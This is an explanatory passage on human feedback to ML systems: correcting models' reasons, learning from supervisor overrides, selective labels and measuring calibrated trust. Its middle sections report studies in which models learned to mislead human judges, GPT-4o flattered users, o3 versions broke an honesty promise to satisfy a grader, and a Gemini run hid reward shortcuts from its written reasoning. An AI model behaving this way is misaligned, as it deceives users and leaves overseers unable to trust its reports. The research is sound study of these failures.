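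The second term contains the correction. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person has marked input $d$ as irrelevant for example $n$, and 0 if not. The bracket contains the gradient, with respect to that input, of the sum of the log probabilities of all the answers. Squaring makes the penalty positive whichever way the input pushes the output. The constant $\lambda_1$ sets how much the correction counts. The third term is a standard penalty that keeps the network's adjustable numbers, $\theta_i$, from growing too large.

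Suppose a simple engine model has an input that is 1 for aircraft parked at gate 12 and 0 for all others, with a weight of 2. The model correctly recommends grounding an aircraft, with a probability of 0.9. The first term is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. For a simple model with two possible answers, the gradient in the second term is the weight times (1 − 2 × 0.9), which is −1.6, and its square is 2.56. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.26. If the model instead reached the same probability from vibration alone, the first term would still be 0.11 but the penalty would be zero. The two models have the same loss under ordinary training, but the added penalty gives the model that ignores the gate a lower loss.

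The researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a small grey square added in one corner. In the training pictures, the square's shade depended on the digit, so the network could read the answer from the square. In the test pictures, the shade was random. A network trained in the ordinary way got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on pictures without squares. The researchers knew exactly where to put the marks because they had added the squares themselves.

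Developers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data they have set aside. This fails if that data contains the same misleading cue, because a network that relies on the cue will score highest. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are of similar size. If $\lambda_1$ is much too high, the network doesn't learn from the answers and does no better than guessing.

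### Turning a correction into new examples

The penalty needs a model with gradients, which rules out decision trees, among others. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, propose a method called CAIPI that changes the training data instead, so it works with any kind of model. It repeats these steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled case, usually one it is unsure about, and gives an answer with an explanation from LIME.
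2. If the answer is wrong, the person supplies the right one.
3. If the answer is right but the explanation cites something irrelevant, the person marks it.
4. For each marked item, the program makes copies of the case in which that item is different and the answer is the same.
5. The program adds the case and its copies to the training data and retrains the model.

If the engine system correctly grounds a vibrating aircraft but cites gate 12 as the reason, the supervisor marks the gate as irrelevant. CAIPI might then add three copies of the flight with the gate changed to 3, 7 and 20, all labelled "ground". The gate no longer predicts the answer in these examples, but vibration still does.

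Teso and Kersting repeated the test with misleading grey squares, using pictures of clothing. Without corrections, the network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. The gradient penalty reached 85% on the same task. A program supplied the corrections instead of a person, and it marked every irrelevant item correctly.

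Another of their experiments shows that the correction may have little effect on some models. They used small coloured images that a model could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels fitted both rules equally well. Simulated corrections favouring one rule clearly moved a model designed to rely on few inputs towards that rule. They barely affected a similar model that spreads its weight over many inputs, because it could go on using both rules.

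### Correcting the leaf-disease networks

Schramowski and colleagues applied a version of the gradient penalty to the networks that had learned to rely on the agar. A plant biologist examined the networks' answers and explanations and judged that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers then simulated the rest of the interaction by marking everything outside the leaf as irrelevant in every image.

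They had no images of leaves without agar, so they tested whether the hyperspectral network still depended on the background by replacing the background with a uniform average value, calculated from either the background areas or whole images. The figures below are averages of the accuracy on healthy and diseased leaves, so guessing would score 50%.

| Network and test images | Before correction | After correction |
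|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original images | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average colour of whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original images | 89% | 87% |

The corrected hyperspectral network based its predictions only on the leaf, and often on the disease spots. It did slightly worse on the original images and much better on one of the altered sets. The drop on the original images is to be expected, because the agar did predict disease in the laboratory and the network could no longer use it. A developer who judged the correction by ordinary test accuracy would have rejected it.

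The ordinary colour network never completely stopped using the background, whatever settings the researchers tried. The hyperspectral network recognised diseased tissue mainly from wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images didn't contain. Forbidding a bad reason therefore works only if the data contains the information needed for a better one.

### Where corrections go wrong

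Marking reasons takes more work than marking answers. The biologist could cover a whole dataset with one judgment because the background was irrelevant in every image. But often a reading matters in only some cases, so a supervisor would have to mark each case separately. In a test on small coloured images, Ross and colleagues needed marks on about 1,000 examples, 5% of the data, to make a network switch rules. They reduced this to 50 by including marked examples in every training batch.

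They also suggest a method that needs no marks. The developers train one model, then train another with a penalty on the inputs the first one used most, and so on. An expert compares the models and chooses the one with the best reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already ignored the squares. This method could save an expert a lot of time, but only if one of the models happens to have good reasons.

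Experts can be wrong about the reasons. Suppose gate 12 is next to a building site and engines parked there take in dust. A supervisor who marks the gate as irrelevant would remove a useful warning, and CAIPI would add copies of the case with labels that may be false. CAIPI's tests don't measure the damage from such mistakes because the simulated corrections were always right. People's marks may also be imprecise, which is partly why Ross and colleagues use a penalty instead of deleting the marked inputs. EluciDebug has an undo button for a similar reason.

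An expert may also know that one reason is bad without knowing which would be good. The leaf networks could identify some infected leaves before any spots were visible, when even a plant biologist can't be sure which part of the leaf should matter. Ruling out the agar was safe, but telling the network exactly where to look would have limited it to the signs that biologists already know.

A correction can also fix the explanation without removing the bad reason. For example, a network's output might be flat when the gate input is exactly 0 or exactly 1 and change steeply only in between. No real aircraft has a value in between, so the gradient is zero for every training example and the penalty disappears, but moving the aircraft to another gate would still change the recommendation. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be zero even for inputs that matter. Accuracy in their digit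 test recovered on pictures with random squares, so the problem did not occur there. A network could also drop the gate number and rely on a stand-in, such as the identity of the ground crew. Researchers can check for a bad reason by changing the suspected cue and seeing whether the answer changes, as Schramowski and colleagues did with the background.

In other cases the supervisor can't make a correction because the explanation omits the cue. Ross and colleagues combined measurements of flowers with measurements from breast cancer patients in one dataset. Their network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements, so it depended on them. But LIME identified only one important input, a cancer measurement, so a supervisor relying on LIME would have had no reason to correct the network's use of the flower measurements.

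A system may also misunderstand a correction given in ordinary language, or fail to keep it. TEIRESIAS printed its interpretation of each new rule for approval and then stored the rule permanently. If a supervisor tells a language model that the temperature sensor is new and reads too high, the correction affects later answers only while it is part of the text the model receives, unless the system saves it or the developers train the model on it. The model's acknowledgement of the correction is not evidence that either has happened.

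### Correcting a system and trusting it

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a system less when they were asked to correct it. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes drawn around what a system had supposedly identified as faces. The boxes were wrong in 18 of the photographs. In half the conditions, participants had to fix the boxes and believed that the system learned from their corrections between rounds. The other participants only said whether each result was right. The researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance, and made accuracy rise, fall or stay constant over the rounds.

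People who fixed the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved. The researchers suggest that fixing mistakes takes time and effort, which makes the mistakes easier to remember. Fixing the boxes accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants corrected the system's answers, not its reasons, since a box around a face doesn't explain why the system put it there.

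The same researchers, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, have since tested corrections to reasons in two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). A system decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks and listed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some participants changed the list to the words they thought most relevant, some corrected only the answers and rated the words, and some gave the system no feedback. Trust did not differ significantly between these groups in either experiment.

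The 2026 paper attributes the difference from the face task to subjectivity. A face is either in the box or not, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so changing them may feel less like correcting a faulty system's mistakes. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the experiments did not vary subjectivity on its own. The original finding also looks less secure now. The paper repeats the face task with 107 people, reusing some of the 2020 data. Its abstract says that giving feedback lowered trust, but its test of trust in that experiment found no significant difference.

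In both text experiments, participants in every group thought the system had become more accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. This included people who had given it no feedback and had no reason to think it was learning. A supervisor's impression that a system has improved is therefore poor evidence that their corrections worked.

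## How supervisor feedback can teach the wrong lesson

Supervisors override a system's recommendations for many reasons, and the right change to the system depends on the reason. The simplest way for the system to learn from an override is to treat the supervisor's choice as the correct answer, but this ignores the reason. In the table below, the system has recommended grounding an aircraft and the supervisor has cleared it to fly.

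| Why the supervisor cleared it | What the model learns from the label "clear" | What the developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave too much weight to a harmless vibration | To give it less weight | Retrain on the case |
| The temperature sensor was new and read too high | To ignore real jumps in temperature | Add sensor replacements to the data |
| Airline policy was to inspect the engine at the next stop | That the engine was sound | Add the policy as a separate rule |
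| The shift was ending and nobody read the chart | Nothing useful | Leave the case out |
| The supervisor misread the chart | The supervisor's mistake | Correct the label |

Hospitals have some of the largest records of overrides, because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' records. They judged between 63.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, but between 0% and 95% for drug interaction alerts. A system that treated every override as correct would therefore learn mostly good lessons about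 allergies but, in some hospitals, very bad ones about drug interactions.

An override can be appropriate even when the alert was right. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who prescribes the drug and orders extra blood tests has taken the warning seriously. Doctors also cited bad data, such as an out-of-date medication list.

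Some overrides only postpone the decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease 742 times. In 650 of these cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Other overrides reflect how a hospital organises its work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about patients' home medications that appears when doctors start their part of a review before pharmacists have finished theirs.

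Asking supervisors for their reasons may not solve this problem, because they often don't give useful ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they selected "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". *Why do users override alerts?* uses a language model to summarise such comments so that hospitals can improve their alerts. This saves reading time but can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down. An airline would probably learn more by asking for a proper reason in a few selected cases than by requiring one every time.

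### A log with 96% agreement

Acceptances are also ambiguous. Suppose the supervisor accepts 78 of the engine system's 80 right recommendations and 18 of its 20 wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Machine wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The log records 96% agreement, but only 78 of the 96 accepted recommendations were right, or 81%. Since 80% of all the recommendations were right, an acceptance is almost no evidence that the machine was correct. An override is better evidence, because it raises the chance that the machine was wrong from 20% to 50%, but the log contains only four.

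If the system treats the supervisor's choices as correct, it adds 100 labels to its training data, and only 80 of them are right. Eighteen of the 20 wrong labels are the machine's errors, which now look as if a human had confirmed them. The other two are the supervisor's mistakes. A new model that reproduced all these labels would score 100% against the log but be right in only 80 cases.

A more careful supervisor might accept the same 78 right recommendations but only two of the wrong ones. Agreement would fall to 80%, but 96 of the 100 labels would be right. High agreement can therefore come from a good machine or from a supervisor who rarely catches its errors. The supervisor may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence.

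The developers can distinguish these possibilities by auditing outcomes. For example, mechanics could inspect 32 engines chosen at random from the 96 accepted cases, and would find about six wrong recommendations. The choice has to be random because inspecting only doubtful cases would miss errors that nobody doubted.

Inspections are expensive, so the airline might first ask a second supervisor to judge each case without seeing the recommendation. Suppose this person is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the machine. The second supervisor would disagree with about 14 of the 18 accepted errors and about 16 of the 78 right recommendations. Mechanics could then find most of the errors by inspecting about 30 engines instead of 96. The disagreements alone would be poor labels, since the machine was right in about half of them. The second opinion would also catch fewer errors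 if both supervisors and the machine tended to misjudge the same engines.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Audits are harder when the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a lender, who must make a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it, and an employer, who must hire a candidate to see their work. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

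Supervisor feedback can push a model's errors in one direction. Suppose the airline's system recommends grounding 40 aircraft and clearing 60, and the supervisor accepts every recommendation. Twelve of the groundings are unnecessary, and eight of the cleared aircraft have a fault. Mechanics discover the unnecessary groundings when they open the engines, but the faulty aircraft may fly for weeks without trouble. If the developers count each uneventful flight as a sound engine, every correction in the data changes "ground" to "clear", so the next model will ground fewer aircraft. A lender's model is pushed toward approving fewer loans, because the lender sees the loans that went bad but not the good borrowers it turned away.

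In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering the problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

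The developers can't assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar files, because the officer may have noticed something that isn't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a further complication that generally leaves a range of possible answers instead of a single one. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that missing outcomes can cause trouble even when the file is complete. One common correction gives extra weight to known cases that resemble the unknown ones, but if supervisors clear every engine of a certain kind, there are no inspected engines of that kind to weight.

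De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' consistency instead. If experienced supervisors almost always clear a certain kind of engine, developers label those engines "clear" even though nobody inspected them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method that combines such labels with observed outcomes. The tests simulated decisions like those at a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if staff investigate a call. The method performed best in every simulation except the one designed to make it fail. Its weakness is that experts may agree because they share a mistake.

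Disagreement between experts can also help. Suppose each aircraft is randomly assigned to one of two supervisors. The stricter one grounds 30 in every 100 and mechanics find 15 faults, while the other grounds 20 and they find 12. The ten extra groundings reveal three extra faults, so about 30% of these borderline engines are faulty, assuming the stricter supervisor would ground every aircraft that the other would. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) generalizes this approach and concludes that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong.

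A randomised trial requires fewer assumptions. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which chance determines whether an officer sees the AI's advice. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. Officers without the advice approve 700 loans, of which 70 default, and officers with it approve 720, of which 60 default. Because chance formed the groups, both should contain about the same number of people who would default, so the results can be compared without knowing what would have happened to any particular refused applicant. The officers with advice turned away about ten more people who would have defaulted and approved 30 more applicants who repaid.

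The trial can't show exactly how well the AI would do alone, because no one learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose the officers refused 15 applicants whom the AI would have approved. On these cases, the AI would have made anywhere from 15 more mistakes than the officers, if all the applicants would have defaulted, to 15 fewer, if all would have repaid. The airline can reduce this kind of uncertainty by inspecting some cleared aircraft at random, but to do the same, a lender would have to make some loans that it expects to lose money on.

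### Rewarding approval

Developers can use the supervisor's approval as a training reward as well as a label, which rewards the system for being more convincing. In the example with 96% agreement, if the system writes more persuasive explanations and the supervisor stops overriding it, two more right recommendations and two more wrong ones are accepted. The reward rises from 96 to 100, but the number of right decisions stays at 80.

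In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect in an experiment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a formula that predicts people's judgments. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They asked 35 people experienced in reading tasks and ten students with programming experience to judge whether the outputs were correct. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

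The reward for one of the two reading models came from people's judgments of answers to such questions, and the reward for the other came from users' general preferences between chatbots.

| | Reading, task judgments | Reading, chatbot preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval after training | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgments that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
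| Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved with training. In the first column, people judged the trained models' output less accurately than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, so people were not putting in less effort. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write.

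The models were small, and the programming reward only imitated human judgment by checking whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The time limits also made errors more likely, although many supervisors work under similar pressure. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This is good evidence for training on audited outcomes where developers can get them.

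OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

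The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's own checks failed to stop the release. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal that people were approving of the wrong thing.

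OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to its testers' judgment, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training. Neither statement reported how well the promised changes worked.

### Learning what the grader wants

A system can also learn what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, tends to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same way as one trying to do what the developers want.

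The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore gave models beliefs that put the two in conflict. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. The documents did not describe how an AI behaves, so the models could not simply imitate an example. The measure of reward-seeking is

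$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model shows behaviour $f$. In the first term the grader ($G$) prefers $f$ and the developer ($D$) prefers the opposite, and in the second term their preferences are swapped. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model that were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and had no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The difference was smaller for an earlier version, which broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 sets of coding tasks,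 the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use.

The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified that party each time. The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they don't measure how reward-seeking the released model was. The trend also varied between tasks. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

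If the airline rewards its system whenever the supervisor accepts a recommendation, the supervisor becomes the grader. A reward-seeking system would then recommend the right decision where it expects the supervisor to notice an error, but might not do so elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues doubt that training on more varied cases would solve this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that does what its developers intend. They recommend measuring reward-seeking throughout training and looking for ways to reduce it. Random audits should help the airline, since a system that can't predict which recommendations mechanics will check does best by getting all of them right.

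### Penalising what the model writes

A supervisor who sees a bad reason in a system's explanation may want to mark it down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains how Google learned by accident what this can do to a language model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the reasoning the model wrote while working on a problem. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

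Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the training run, the use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

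In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the written reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Both were single runs, and the penalised run was small and not part of any model Google released. Google cites the finding as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

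The same could happen if supervisors gave low ratings to explanations that mention gate 12. The system could raise its ratings by leaving the gate out of its explanations while still using it to decide which aircraft to ground. Ross and colleagues instead penalized the effect of an input on their networks' output. An airline that wants to correct a bad reason should therefore target the gate number's effect on the decision and leave the written reasoning alone, so that the reasoning remains useful as evidence.

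### Updates that break the supervisor's expectations

Feedback that improves a model can also cause trouble, because it can make supervisors' knowledge of the model's failures out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developers then replace it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

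The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether boxes were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could accept it or pay for a computation that was always right. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the computation earned nothing after its fee. Marvin was right 80% of the time and failed on boxes with certain visible features, such as blue squares, which workers could learn to recognise.

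A worker who has learned exactly when Marvin fails will accept 80 right answers in 100 boxes, use the computation for the other 20, and earn $3.20. If an update raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%, but all 15 errors are on boxes that the worker has learned to trust, the worker will accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earn $0.20 per 100 boxes until they notice the change.

In the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Workers did worse than they would have with the old version when the update introduced new kinds of errors, and better when it only removed old ones. The game isolates this effect because workers had no expertise of their own, but a supervisor who can judge an engine independently might notice the new errors sooner.

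Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

In the example above, compatibility, the share of the old model's successes that the new model also gets right, is 65/80, or 0.81. The researchers also trained models on 200 real cases and then retrained them on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. Accuracy improved, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model failed on 60% of the cases the old model had got right.

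Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

$L$ is the usual penalty for errors, and $D$ is the same penalty counted only on cases the old model got right. If $\lambda_c$ is 1, an error on one of those cases is penalized twice as much as any other error. In tests on past data, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve this trade-off by fitting updates to individual users. Across six groups of users in one dataset, the average result of eight versions of the method ranged from 6.4% worse to 10.2% better.

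After an incompatible update, a supervisor who has learned that the old model failed after sensor replacements may keep overriding the new model in those cases, even when it is right. If the developers train the new model on these overrides, they teach it the old errors again. They can reduce this risk by telling supervisors what has changed and by recording which version made each recommendation.

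To apply the penalty for new errors, the developers also need to know which of the old recommendations were right. If they judge this from the log with 96% agreement, they will count the 18 accepted errors as successes, and the penalty will make the next model more likely to repeat them. They would need audited outcomes to use the penalty safely.

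## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

A log of acceptances and overrides records a supervisor's reliance on a system, but does not measure their trust in it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone who is vulnerable achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of following the agent. Lee and See use a sequence from psychology in which beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

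Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. At the airline, a supervisor who doubts the system might accept its groundings because each override requires an hour of paperwork.

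*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls overreliance on automation misuse, which can lead people to monitor it badly. Disuse is rejecting automation that could have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

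### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the match between trust and a system's capability in three ways. One is calibration, the overall correspondence between the two. If we express trust as the share of recommendations that a supervisor expects to be right, a supervisor who expects the engine system to be right 80 times in 100 is calibrated. One who expects 95 trusts it too much, and one who expects 60 trusts it too little.

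Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an update lowers the system's accuracy from 80% to 55%, and the supervisor's expectation falls only from 80% to 75%. The supervisor's trust was calibrated before the update, but it has poor resolution because a large change in capability changed it only slightly.

Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular part of the system or a particular situation. With high functional specificity, a supervisor might trust the system's vibration analysis more than its temperature analysis. With high temporal specificity, their trust changes from moment to moment as conditions affect what the system can do.

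Suppose 40 of the 100 recommendations concern engines with a new temperature sensor. The system is right in 26 of these cases (65%) and in 54 of the other 60 (90%). A supervisor who gives every recommendation an 80% chance of being right is calibrated overall, but trusts the system too much on engines with the new sensor and too little on the others.

### Warranted trust

A supervisor's trust can match a system's capability by luck. For example, the supervisor might expect 80% accuracy because the interface looks professional, and the system might happen to be 80% accurate. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by changing how capable the system is and checking whether trust changes too. The supervisor's trust in this example would fail the test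 because it depends on the interface. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk, since a person with nothing to lose has no need to trust. They also argue that anyone who discusses trust in an AI system should state what it is trusted to do, which they call a contract. The airline's supervisor might trust the system to detect worn bearings but not to judge how much delay is acceptable.

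On their account, if the contract is that the recommendations will be correct, high accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful trust. They imagine a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice. A person can still use it if an explanation reveals which kinds of case it gets right. For instance, if the model is always right about one engine type and always wrong about another, a supervisor who knows this can make the right decision every time.

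### Matching the overall rate

A supervisor who knows that the system is right 80% of the time might decide to accept 80% of its recommendations. The table compares that policy with two others on the same 100 recommendations to ground or clear an aircraft, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Policy | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
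|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Accept 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| Accept selectively | 74 | 8 | 82% | 74 + 12 = 86 |

The random policy matches the machine's reliability exactly and gives the worst result. The selective supervisor has almost the same acceptance rate but makes 18 more correct decisions. If $a_R$ is the share of right recommendations that a supervisor accepts and $a_W$ the share of wrong ones, the number of correct decisions is

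$$80\,a_R + 20\,(1 - a_W)$$

A supervisor who cannot tell the two kinds apart accepts both at the same rate $a$, and the total becomes $20 + 60a$. This is highest when $a$ is 1, so such a supervisor should accept everything. Schemmer and colleagues likewise argue that when errors follow no detectable pattern, people should always follow the machine if it is better than they are on average, and never if it is worse. Judging each case is worthwhile only when errors are systematic, because people can learn to recognise them.

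Even fairly specific trust may not improve decisions. A supervisor who knows only that the system is 65% accurate with new sensors should still accept all 40 of those recommendations, because overriding all of them would correct 14 errors and create 26.

### Measures of reliance

Researchers commonly measure overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and underreliance as the share of right ones that they reject:

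$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}} \qquad \text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right recommendations overridden}}{\text{all right recommendations}}$$

The selective supervisor scores 8/20, or 40%, for overreliance and 6/80, or 7.5%, for underreliance. Schemmer and colleagues object that these figures don't show whether the advice changed the supervisor's decisions. A supervisor who accepts a wrong recommendation may have been misled by it, or might have made the same mistake without it. They therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards.

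| First decision | Recommendation | Cases | Correct after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues' two measures use only the middle rows, in which the person and the machine disagreed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

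$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \text{CA}_i} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \text{IA}_i}$$

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. $\text{CA}_i$ is 1 for each such case, and $\text{CAIR}_i$ is 1 if the person then switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. $\text{IA}_i$ is 1 for each of these, and $\text{CSR}_i$ is 1 if the person kept the right answer. All four variables are 0 otherwise. The supervisor's RAIR is 14/20, or 70%, and their RSR is 12/14, or 86%. Of the eight wrong recommendations they accepted, only two led them to change a right decision to a wrong one.

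Neither measure counts the six shared mistakes. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of how advice changes minds, but an airline would still want to know about six engines that everyone misjudged. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs and how serious each mistake is.

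A single score for appropriate reliance can also be misleading, because when most advice is right, people can raise the score by following more of it without getting better at spotting errors. The random supervisor, for example, would go from 68 correct decisions to 74 by accepting 90% of recommendations instead of 80%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

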